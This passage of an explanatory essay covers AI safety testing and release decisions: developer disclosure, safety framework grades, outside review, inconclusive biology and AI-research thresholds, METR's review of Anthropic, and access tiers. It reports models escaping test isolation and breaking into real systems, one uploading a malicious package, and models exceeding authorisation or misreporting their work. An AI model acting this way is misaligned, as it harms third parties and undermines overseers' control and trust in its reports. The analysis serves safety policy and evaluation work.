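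Developers already have most of this information when they finish a test, so publishing it would take little extra work. Yet in the nine public documents from frontier developers that Kaur reviewed, only one result included the exact numbers of both failures and trials. None of the documents reported how far the trials depended on each other.

### How much developers publish

Many models are released without published safety results. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that only 31 had a published safety result that the researchers could match to the specific model. Nine of the 857, or 1.1%, had one by the time of release. Outsiders can't use results published later to judge the decision to release,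 though a hospital can still use them to choose between models.

The 3.6% partly reflects how SemiAnalysis counted. Arab48 reports that the total included 116 research models as well as 741 for products, and that the firm didn't extend a main model's results to its other sizes and versions. A company that tested one model in a family of ten and published the result would therefore score 10%. SemiAnalysis warned against using the figures to rank companies and pointed out that companies may have run tests without publishing them. It gave no comparable figure for American developers. But it did find that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests for all three of hacking, biological and loss-of-control dangers.

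Outsiders can fill some of these gaps. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, noted that the Chinese company Z.ai had reported no results on agent-security benchmarks for its model GLM-5.2. CAISI then measured how often attackers could hijack the model through emails, calendar events and documents.

Developers' general safety policies are easier to find than their test results, but the policies get poor marks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that matched its best peer on every criterion would have scored 54%, which means much of the shortfall isn't due to unsolved science. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. All twelve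 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, which makes it hard for a reviewer to tell whether a safety case has met its goal.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, graded nine companies' frameworks:

| Company | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C |
| Meta | C- |
| xAI | D |
| Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud | D- |
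| DeepSeek, Mistral | F |

Seven researchers and governance experts set the grades, using public data and information from the companies. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* says Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the institute's survey and that Mistral considers the index unsuited to a company that releases open models. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the graders think Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped commitments to pause.

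These ratings mostly measure what companies promise in writing. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that written commitments may not match practice, and that they scored whether a commitment existed rather than how good it was. A company could therefore score well and test its models poorly, or the reverse. The ratings are more useful for checking whether outsiders could hold a company to its policy, which is difficult when the policy uses phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate".

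### Conflicts of interest and access

A company that writes its own safety case has a financial interest in the conclusion, and hiring outside testers only partly solves this. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google paid several outside groups for their time and let them choose their own methods. They had several weeks with an early version of the model and could turn off its safety filters, but they couldn't look inside it. DeepMind's own experts then judged how severe the harmful outputs were and whether they crossed the company's thresholds.

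Payment is probably the smaller problem, since financial auditors also take money from the companies they examine. It matters more that the company selected the testers, gave them an earlier version than the one it released, and judged the severity of what they found. A better arrangement would let the testers publish their own severity ratings, with the company's disagreements alongside. Kaur argues that independent evaluators should also judge the design of a test, including whether it was large enough and close enough to real use to support the developer's claim.

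The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case were more independent, but they had to work from published documents. They spent much of their time reconstructing things DeepMind may already have had, such as a description of the whole system and an analysis of how it could cause harm. METR had closer contact with Anthropic when reviewing the company's risk reports.

For the strongest kind of review, Barrett and colleagues want trusted outsiders to run tests, read logs of the model's work, watch the monitors in operation and see how results change with different prompts. If a developer can't allow this, they want it to provide at least sample logs, examples of failures and near misses, and proof that the promised controls were in place. The medical assistant's reviewers, for instance, would need to see whether the nurses who check its replies during a trial ever reject one, and how long they spend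 on each. A developer may have good reasons to keep some details secret, such as exactly how a monitor works, which an attacker could exploit. The reviewers suggest that the developer say publicly that such evidence exists and what part it plays in the argument, and show the evidence itself to trusted reviewers.

Time is another obstacle. One round of criticism took four person-months, with no second round in which DeepMind could answer, and developers release models faster than that. The reviewers say that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing documents before going further. A developer could also bring reviewers in while it is still designing the tests, when it is easy to replace nine versions of one challenge with nine different challenges.

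The reviewers worry that public criticism could discourage developers from publishing safety cases. DeepMind drew 20 objections by publishing its argument. Unless customers, an agreement or the law requires a safety case, it is easier for a company to avoid such criticism by publishing nothing.

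## Deciding when the tests are inconclusive

Reviewers can find every gap in a safety case and still not know whether the model is dangerous. The developer then has to decide what to do with the model, even though the test results don't show whether it has crossed a capability threshold. The developer has five main options, which it can combine.

| Option | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
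| Assume the model has crossed the threshold | The safeguards are in place before anyone settles the question | It costs as much as a real crossing, and nobody may know how to build the safeguards |
| Narrow the use | Some people still benefit, and a mistake does less damage | It doesn't help if the danger lies in the uses that remain |
| Buy more evidence | A good study may settle the question and improve the tests for the next model | Studies are slow, and their results may be ambiguous too |
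| Delay | The developer can reverse it at any time | Users lose the benefit, and waiting produces no evidence by itself |
| Proceed and disclose the doubt | Customers and officials can take their own precautions | It doesn't protect third parties, such as the victims of an attack |

The choice depends heavily on how hard the safeguards are to put in place. If the developer of the medical assistant already has a table of checked doses, it can start using the table without first finding out whether the assistant needs it. If the safeguard doesn't exist yet, a developer that assumes the worst has to stop.

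### What another study is worth

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being able to help a novice make a biological weapon. The developer can release it with or without a filter that would stop this misuse but also block some legitimate research. Assume that a year of needless filtering would lose 10 units of research value, and that a year of unfiltered access to a dangerous model would do 100 units of expected damage. The expected loss is then 0.2 × 100 = 20 without the filter and 0.8 × 10 = 8 with it. Without further evidence, the developer should use the filter.

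A perfect study would bring the cost down to zero, so no study of this model can be worth more than 8 units. Suppose a realistic one recognises 90% of dangerous models and raises a false alarm about 20% of harmless ones. If the developer keeps the filter after an alarm and removes it otherwise, the expected cost is

0.2 × 0.1 × 100 + 0.8 × 0.2 × 10 = 3.6

and the study is worth 8 − 3.6 = 4.4 units, minus its price. But this assumes an immediate answer. If the study takes three months, with the filter on in the meantime, its result is useful for only nine months of the year and is worth 3.3 units. If it takes the whole year and a stronger model then replaces this one, it comes too late for the decision.

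Accuracy matters as much as speed. If the study recognised only 60% of dangerous models, the developer should keep the filter even after a reassuring result, because too many dangerous models would get one. A study helps with this decision only if its result could change it. With these figures, that means recognising at least 68% of dangerous models, or about 97% if the damage were 1,000 units instead of 100.

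For very severe harms, the developer may therefore do better to spend the money on the filter. A filter that blocked half as much legitimate research would save 4 units, more than the three-month study would, and it would remain useful for later models. These figures are invented, and a real developer would have to guess most of them. But even a rough calculation is useful, because the developer has to say beforehand which result would change its decision.

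### Two precautionary decisions about biology

Anthropic faced this kind of decision in May 2025, before releasing Claude Opus 4. Since October 2024, it had required an affirmative case that each model was far enough from the capability thresholds, so an inconclusive result counted against the model.

In one test from Anthropic's system card for Opus 4, people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who could also use Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Each average had a margin of plus or minus 13 percentage points, so the ratio could have been as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3. Even someone with a good plan would still have much to do before they had a working weapon. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold, and released it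 to the public with the stronger ASL-3 protections, which include filters for dangerous requests and tighter security around the weights. Anthropic later wrote that these protections had proved feasible at a reasonable cost to the company.

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later about ChatGPT Agent, a product that could browse the web and run code for its users. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no definitive evidence the model had reached the company's High threshold for biology, but it treated the model as High anyway and turned on the matching safeguards. OpenAI presented this as a cautious choice, whereas Anthropic's rule required it to act unless it could rule out the danger, but users got a filtered product in both cases.

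Both companies already had the safeguards they needed, so it was fairly easy to be cautious. Treating Astra as Critical a year later would have been far harder for OpenAI, because it would have had to halt the model's development.

Anthropic also tried to get more evidence by supporting a long wet-lab trial, in which participants do real laboratory work instead of answering questions. The results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time it finished. A trial that the research organisation Active Site ran in the summer of 2025 shows how a large study can produce ambiguous results. In it, 153 novices attempted harmless laboratory tasks that resembled the steps of making a virus. About 5% of those with AI help completed the core steps, compared with about 7% of those who had only the internet. For a typical single task, Active Site estimated that AI made success 1.4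 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6, so AI could have been a slight hindrance or a considerable help.

An old result can still be evidence about a newer model, though mostly in one direction. If novices had clearly benefited from the old model, they would probably benefit from a stronger one too, but the stronger model might still help them even if the old one hadn't.

In February 2026, Anthropic described its position on biology as a "zone of ambiguity" in which it couldn't argue strongly that the risk was either low or high, and it kept its safeguards on. It had also hoped that reaching a threshold would help it persuade governments and other developers to act, but inconclusive evidence was much less useful for that. A developer can restrict its own model because of a danger it can't rule out, but it will have trouble getting a competitor to do the same.

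### The AI research threshold

Anthropic also has a threshold for models that speed up AI research. Such a model could make every other danger arrive sooner, even if it had no outside customers. Under the policy in force until February 2026, that threshold was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. Once a model crossed it, Anthropic had to identify the main risks from the model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them.

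On 10 February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 was below this line. It added that it was becoming harder to confidently rule the threshold out, and that doing so required judgments "more subjective than we would like". Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of the automated tests that they no longer helped settle the question, and Anthropic relied partly on a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Their estimates of how much it raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, which suggests they weren't all measuring the same thing.

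Besides making this judgment, Anthropic published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Anthropic thus did part of what it would have had to do if it had declared that the model crossed the threshold, so a wrong answer about the threshold would have mattered less. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of the report and thought Anthropic had presented its evidence clearly for the most part.

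METR was less satisfied with the research section of Anthropic's first Risk Report, which came out later that month. In May, METR (2026) judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. An internal survey on the use of the models provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, framing and coarse questions. Earlier METR research had also found that people answer such questions poorly. Anthropic's argument also left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

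The current version of the threshold covers that possibility. A model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost. A model also reaches it if Anthropic observes *or expects* overall AI capabilities to progress at twice the normal rate, the automation of research is plausibly a substantial cause, and a continuing trend would probably bring further acceleration. Twice the rate means two years of normal progress in one year, so if a normal year multiplies the effective resources behind a model by nine, a doubled year must multiply them by 81. Doubling researchers' productivity might fall well short of that, since they would still have to wait for computers to finish their experiments.

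Anthropic clarified this definition in April 2026 and revised it in July. Under the July revision, a steady overall rate of progress doesn't count as crossing the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic argues that the threshold should mark the start of runaway improvement, and a steady trend might continue without accelerating. This is fair, but the change makes the threshold harder to reach, and Anthropic acknowledges that the idea has been hard to turn into a measurement.

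### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had lowered its confidence in this assessment because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. METR then spent eleven weeks checking the assessment, from 12 August to 29 October.

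According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the project. METR held about 15 interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. It saw the benchmark scores of unreleased models and data on computing power, staffing and AI use. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

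In METR's main measurement, a combined benchmark score for Anthropic's models has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Taking the other evidence into account, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

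The result depends on the method of analysis. Bot Mutiny reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative methods, and a figure of 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' capabilities, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

METR is confident that faster growth in computing power didn't cause the change. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls and interviews, staff using the strongest internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If progress has only doubled, either the staff overestimate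 their gains or most of those gains don't lead to better models. Self-reports are therefore a poor way to tell how close a company is to this threshold.

METR also found no bottleneck that would clearly stop further progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail.

Even with this much access, the measurement doesn't settle whether progress has doubled, since the interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. But Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considered the evidence as a whole alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed the policy's threshold.

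METR also reviewed the August Risk Report, which covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public report with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

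Anthropic's public statement was accurate as far as that indicator went, since 1.97 is less than two. But readers couldn't tell that the company was almost at the threshold and unsure which side it was on. A developer that proceeds and discloses its doubts has to say how large they are, or outsiders will assume the result was well within the limit.

#### The redactions

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. The public version, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), omits most of the evidence METR had found most informative, which Anthropic removed to keep other developers from learning how to speed up their AI R&D. METR could say that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, and it shared its main conclusions freely. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* notes that most of the reasoning behind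 the 80% figure is missing from the public version.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might give others a roadmap, which would increase the risk METR is worried about.

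This argument for secrecy is better than most companies have, because the evidence of danger partly describes how to create that danger. Secrecy also suits Anthropic commercially, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed. They have to take METR's conclusion largely on trust. A second reviewer with the same access could reduce that problem while the roadmap stayed private.

On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic declared in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. If the threshold's definition had not included the words "or expect", the company could have kept waiting for a measurement to settle the matter, perhaps until after the acceleration the threshold was meant to warn of. The drawback of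 a threshold that depends on expectations is that outsiders can't show when the company should have formed them, though by METR's account that might have been in July.

Once the threshold is declared met, Anthropic's current policy requires at least one full outside review of any Risk Report that covers models above the threshold and has significant redactions. At this level, the company also plans to keep records of all critical development work and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to stop development just because it has reached the threshold.

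### The dispute over the rewritten policy

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped its commitment to pause when adequate safeguards weren't in place. Under the earlier version, it might have had to stop.

Anthropic's case starts with what the old policy would have required at higher levels. The company cites a study by the research organisation RAND, which found that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining the higher levels so loosely that it could easily comply, but it thought this would defeat the purpose. It also found little political interest in regulation that would bind its competitors. It argues that if it stopped alone, it would lose its ability to do safety research.

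Anthropic also says it kept the parts of its old policy that worked. That policy pushed staff to build better filters in time for a launch, and the company wants its new Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, to have the same effect. The goals aren't binding, but Anthropic will publicly grade its progress on them.

Critics think Anthropic removed the one part of the policy that could have required a sacrifice. Mowshowitz writes that the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls the new version a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, since the company can change it at any time and outsiders have to trust its judgment of which arguments are strong. Nathan Calvin, whose criticism Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, objects that Anthropic abandoned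 its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it can't give enough assurance about the risk.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to Calvin with a list of decisions that had lost the company money or influence. They included very strict biology filters, support for California's AI law and the delayed release of its Mythos model. In November 2026 Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, so a company can still choose to stop without a binding promise to do so. But such a choice gives other people less to rely on than a promise would. An employee who joined because Anthropic had promised to stop under certain conditions could have held it to that promise, but can't hold it to a decision it hasn't made yet.

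The two sides disagree more about the purpose of a promise than about the facts. Anthropic is right that a promise nobody can keep is of little use, and that a developer stopping alone might not lower the total risk. But according to its own policy, the situation it fears, in which it stops and careless rivals continue, "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the commitment in anticipation. It could instead have kept a promise to stop, included an exception for that situation, and asked an outside body to judge whether the exception applied.

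The new policy still contains some conditional promises to delay. If Anthropic has or will soon have a model above the research threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it will delay until it matches their safety measures. Evidence about what competitors are building is seldom clear, and when it is in doubt, these conditions give Anthropic no duty to wait. The 2024 policy, by contrast, obliged Anthropic to add safeguards when it was unsure of a model's abilities. The new policy thus moves part of the burden of proof from those who want to go ahead to those who want to stop.

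### The burden of proof for a release

The main practical reason to put the burden of proof on the developer is that it has the evidence. Mowshowitz notes that including the latest internal models raised the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Someone with only the public models could argue that progress hadn't sped up at all, apart from one jump. If outsiders had to prove that Anthropic had crossed its threshold, they would need the company's permission to start. The developer also chooses the release date and receives the revenue, so it can pay for the tests and wait for their results.

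Delaying a release can also harm people who have no say in the decision. Patients who would have gone to hospital on the medical assistant's advice don't know they are missing it, so the developer won't hear from them. The standard for release should therefore depend on how much worse a mistaken release would be than a needless delay, rather than ruling out release whenever there is doubt.

With *L* again as the ratio of these costs, the odds that the system is unsafe have to be below 1/*L*, which means a chance below 1/(1 + *L*). For the medical assistant, the limits might look like this:

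| Deployment | *L* | Highest tolerable chance that the assistant is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Short trial in which a nurse reads every reply first | 1 | 50% |
| A few clinics, where the developer can end access the same day | 9 | 10% |
| Anyone who signs up | 99 | 1% |
| Open weights | 999 | 0.1% |

The values of *L* are illustrative, and someone other than the developer should agree to them. The developer then has to meet the standard for the deployment it wants, and again for each wider one.

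The rule allows some deployment even if nobody can prove an AI system safe, because no row in the table requires certainty and there are options between a full release and none. With the doubtful clean test, the chance that the assistant is unsafe is 17% at best, which is too high for the clinics but low enough for the trial with a nurse. The developer can help some patients through this smaller deployment while it looks for better evidence.

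This reply is weaker when the narrow deployment is itself dangerous. A model that speeds up AI research does so inside the company, so withholding it from the public would barely reduce the risk. The developer would have to limit what the model does internally. For example, it could let the model write code for people to review but bar it from choosing its successor's training data, or cap the computing power it can use for experiments. The model would still be useful under such limits, but they would slow the work the company most wants to speed up, and competitors may not accept the same limits.

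The rule will forbid some systems entirely, because even their narrowest useful deployment is too risky. This is a flaw in the rule only if it happens to nearly every system, which would suggest that someone had set *L* too high or that the tests were too poor to tell good systems from bad ones.

When the developer restricts a system because of doubt, it must also say what would end the restriction. For the medical assistant, this could be a test in which independent testers find a planted fault in 29 out of 29 attempts and then find nothing wrong with the real assistant. Without such a condition, a temporary restriction could last for years because nobody had decided what would end it.

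## Choosing who gets access and on what terms

A developer that restricts a model because its safety is in doubt still has to choose how tightly to restrict it. There are roughly six levels of access. With each step down the table below, more people can use the model and the developer has less control over how they use it.

| Level | What the developer needs evidence of | Who is exposed | Whether a mistake can be undone |
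|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated testing | The isolation would hold even if the model were very capable | Owners of outside systems, if the isolation fails | The developer can stop the test, but not reverse a break-in |
| Internal use | The model rarely damages or sabotages the systems it works on | The company, and anyone its systems connect to | Mostly, if the company keeps logs and backups |
| Vetted partners | The partners are honest and can protect their access | The partners, and possible victims if an attacker gets in | The developer can end access the same day |
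| Verified users | The checks keep out nearly all attackers | The users, and victims of any attacker the checks miss | The developer can close accounts, one by one or all together |
| General release with safeguards | The safeguards withstand skilled attackers, and ordinary failures are rare enough | The public | The developer can withdraw the model, but not the harm already done |
| Open weights | The model is safe enough after any change others could make to it | The public, for as long as copies exist | No |

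A model that might sabotage its developer's research is probably a bigger threat inside the company than as a public chatbot, so more users don't always mean more danger. Evidence that supports a wide release doesn't automatically support a narrower one with more permissions.

### Testing as a deployment

A test of hacking ability gives a model tools and a target before the model is deployed. If the model can reach a real network, the owners of that network are as exposed as they would be to a released product, and they haven't agreed to this and don't know it is happening.

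This went wrong at more than one company in 2026. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that two models OpenAI was testing over the summer escaped their isolated environment, gained internet access and breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, from which others might have installed it.

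OpenAI's models escaped an environment meant to contain them, whereas Anthropic's models already had internet access because of a configuration error, even though their instructions described a simulation. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that its models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

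People usually worry about evaluation awareness because a model may behave better when it thinks it is being tested. But in Anthropic's cases, the models seem to have been less careful because they believed nothing was real. It is therefore not enough to tell a model that its targets are fake without also making sure that they are.

At this level, the developer needs evidence about the test environment before it has much evidence about the model. It must decide how strong the isolation should be before the tests show how capable the model is, so it has to assume that the model is at least as good at escaping as the best one so far, and probably better. It should also check the connections before every run, for example by running a simple program inside the environment that tries to reach the internet. If a developer runs 10,000 hacking tests and 1 in 5,000 has an open connection, two tests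 on average will put strangers at risk.

### Internal use

Employees give a new model real code and data, and often permission to change both. Until recently, developers gave this internal use much less attention than a public launch. When Anthropic trained Claude Mythos Preview early in 2026, it was worried enough to hold a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use the model widely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes this as a first for the company, meant to provide assurance that the model wouldn't damage internal systems. The model passed, and staff started using it on 24 February.

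A one-day review can't settle much. Anthropic later reported that early internal versions of the model had taken a few problematic actions, and that oversights it found late in the process could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities. It described clearly disallowed actions as rare, and a short review is most likely to miss rare failures. The review was still worth doing because it could have caught a model that often caused damage, which the company would otherwise have discovered when the damage happened on its own systems.

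The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends evaluating the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use. Anthropic has since gone a little further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei announced an experiment in which the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The delay allows time for slower tests and for people to read the transcripts. It doesn't help if the tests can't detect the problem, or if the company has no rule for what it will do when they find one.

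### Vetted partners: Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available because the model had become very good at finding software flaws and turning them into working attacks, which helps attackers as much as defenders. Instead, it gave the model to organisations that maintain important software, on terms that let them use it only for cybersecurity work.

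Anthropic had several kinds of evidence for this, some more informative than others. In all ten attempts, Mythos Preview solved all 35 hacking puzzles that Anthropic used from the public benchmark Cybench. This mostly showed that the benchmark had become too easy. On CyberGym's 1,507 tasks, which involve reproducing known flaws in real software, the model scored 83%, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6.

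A third test used flaws in an old version of the Firefox browser. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 50 groups of crashes and five attempts at each, 250 in total. The model reliably produced working attacks, whereas Opus 4.6 had produced only two in several hundred attempts in earlier work. But nearly all of Mythos Preview's successes depended on the same two flaws, so the 250 attempts were far from independent. When Anthropic removed those two flaws and ran the test again, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. In total, it used four distinct flaws, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and unreliably. The test left out some of the browser's defences, so it doesn't show how often the model could have broken into an ordinary user's computer.

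Outside testers ran a more realistic test, a simulated attack on a company network that they estimated would take an expert more than ten hours. Mythos Preview was the first frontier model to complete it. The testers concluded that the model could, on its own, attack at least small business networks with weak security.

The strongest evidence came from real software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of the partner programme, the model found thousands of serious flaws that developers hadn't known about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. These findings demonstrated danger, which a high score on a virology quiz only suggests.

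#### No rule required it

Anthropic said in a footnote to the system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the restriction. Under that policy, it had assessed chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and concluded that catastrophic risk remained low. It expected the risk from novel biological weapons to stay low even with a general release. The main reason for the restriction was hacking, which the card covers separately.

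Someone checking only whether Anthropic had followed its own policy would therefore have had no reason to object to a general release. This is a point in favour of judgment over rules, since the company acted on a danger its thresholds didn't capture. But relying on judgment is also a weakness, because a company can lift a restriction that no rule required, and a competitor with a similar model has no duty to follow its example.

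#### Who got in

Anthropic had eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations also received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

The partners received a model with fewer restrictions than a public version would have. Anthropic monitored their use for three categories of request: those that are almost never innocent, such as building a computer worm; a middle category, which includes developing working attacks; and those that are usually innocent, such as looking for flaws. It didn't block any of them, because a filter strict enough to stop an attacker would also have stopped much of the partners' intended work. For a general release, it planned to block the first category and often the second.

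This makes the choice of partners the main safeguard. An honest partner with poor security is also a danger, because anyone who steals its login gets the unblocked model. When Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June, it first required each one to meet its security standards. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the new group came from more than 15 countries and worked in industries such as power, water and healthcare. By then, the first partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws.

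### Verified users

A developer picks its partners one at a time, but it can't do that for tens of thousands of people. At the next level, anyone may apply, and the developer checks who they are and why they need the model. In October 2026, Anthropic turned its checks for security professionals into a programme with three access tiers and moved the existing partners into a tier called Specialized Access. It runs a similar programme for life scientists.

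The evidence has to cover the access checks, including how they perform when many more people apply. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 intends to misuse the model and the checks catch 90% of these. With 200 applicants, probably no attackers will get through (the expected number is 0.02). With 100,000, about ten will. The larger programme therefore needs a second safeguard, such as limits on what each tier can do, even though the checks are equally good in both cases. The developer also has to test whether the checks really catch 90%, perhaps by paying testers to apply with false identities, and to allow for attackers who steal real professionals' accounts.

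Terms of use can partly make up for weaknesses in the checks. According to its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, Anthropic by default requires users of Mythos models to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it can look for misuse. A hospital or a bank may not be allowed to agree to that. Anthropic is preparing an alternative in which automatic monitoring runs on data stored in the customer's own systems. This would protect the customer's privacy, but Anthropic would depend on the automatic monitor to notice misuse that a person might have found in the records.

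Verification can also reduce ordinary mistakes. The developer of the medical assistant could offer verified doctors a version that discusses unusual doses, because a doctor is more likely than a patient to recognise a wrong one. The developer's evidence would then have to include how often doctors catch wrong doses.

### General release with safeguards

Anthropic wrote on 2 June that safely releasing Mythos-level abilities to everyone would require highly robust safeguards. It said it had not yet built them and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either. One week later it released Claude Fable 5, which Nolan (2026) described in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* as the first widespread release from a class of models that Anthropic had initially considered too dangerous.

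The two announcements are easier to reconcile given what the new safeguards do. In June, Anthropic had said the difficulty was making safeguards both strong and precise, since attackers and defenders use the same knowledge of software flaws. Fable 5's safeguards seem to be stronger because they are less precise. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the launch, Fable 5 was identical to Claude Mythos 5, which came out on the same day for existing partners, except that it didn't answer prompts about security, biology, chemistry or distillation (training a new model on another model's answers) and gave poorer answers about building advanced AI. ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class AI model* reported that high-risk questions went to the older Claude Opus 4.8 instead. So a student who asked an innocent chemistry question would still get an answer, but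 from a weaker model.

The safeguards seem to make little difference for most work. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the versions from November 2026, are also the same underlying model. Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3% on a benchmark of scientific research tasks, and Anthropic attributes gaps of this kind to tasks where the safeguards intervene. The safeguards are a much bigger obstacle for people who work in the restricted subjects and can't get verified.

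Because the models are the same, anyone who gets past Fable's safeguards has most of what Anthropic reserves for vetted users. Tests of how the model behaves don't address this. The developer needs evidence that skilled testers who have beaten weaker filters fail to get past these. It also needs to know how quickly it can notice and close a gap, because attackers share methods that work and one success may lead to thousands.

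#### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, more because of ordinary reliability problems than because it might help criminals. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in staying within scope and authorisation, and in how it reported its work to users.

Jain mentioned a trade-off that makes this hard to fix. Suppose a user asks a model to repair one part of a website, and the model needs a password it hasn't been given. It could overstep its authority by looking for a way round the restriction, or it could give up, which is safe but useless if a permitted solution exists. GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to laziness than earlier models, and training a model to keep trying may also train it to overstep.

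To lift a hold like this, OpenAI would need to show that three rates were acceptable at the same time: how often the model exceeds its authority, how often it abandons a task it could properly have finished, and how often it misreports what it did. If the company tolerated one unauthorised action in 10,000 tasks, for instance, it would need 30,000 realistic tasks without any unauthorised action to show with 95% confidence that the rate was within that limit. Jain spoke of an "extremely high bar", but the explanation CBS News reported included no figure for it.

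OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November 2026. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports fewer improper actions in simulated workplaces than with GPT-6 Astra. In two tests, however, the new model more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work. Added instructions in OpenAI's coding product substantially reduced these omissions. Reporting to users was one of the two areas where GPT-6.1 had fallen short. Because OpenAI has not published a standard for release, nobody outside the company can tell whether the successor met it or whether OpenAI weighed the faults differently this time.

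#### Anthropic's pause

In his post of 30 November, Amodei also announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. The pause doesn't apply to models that are already public, such as Fable 5.2.

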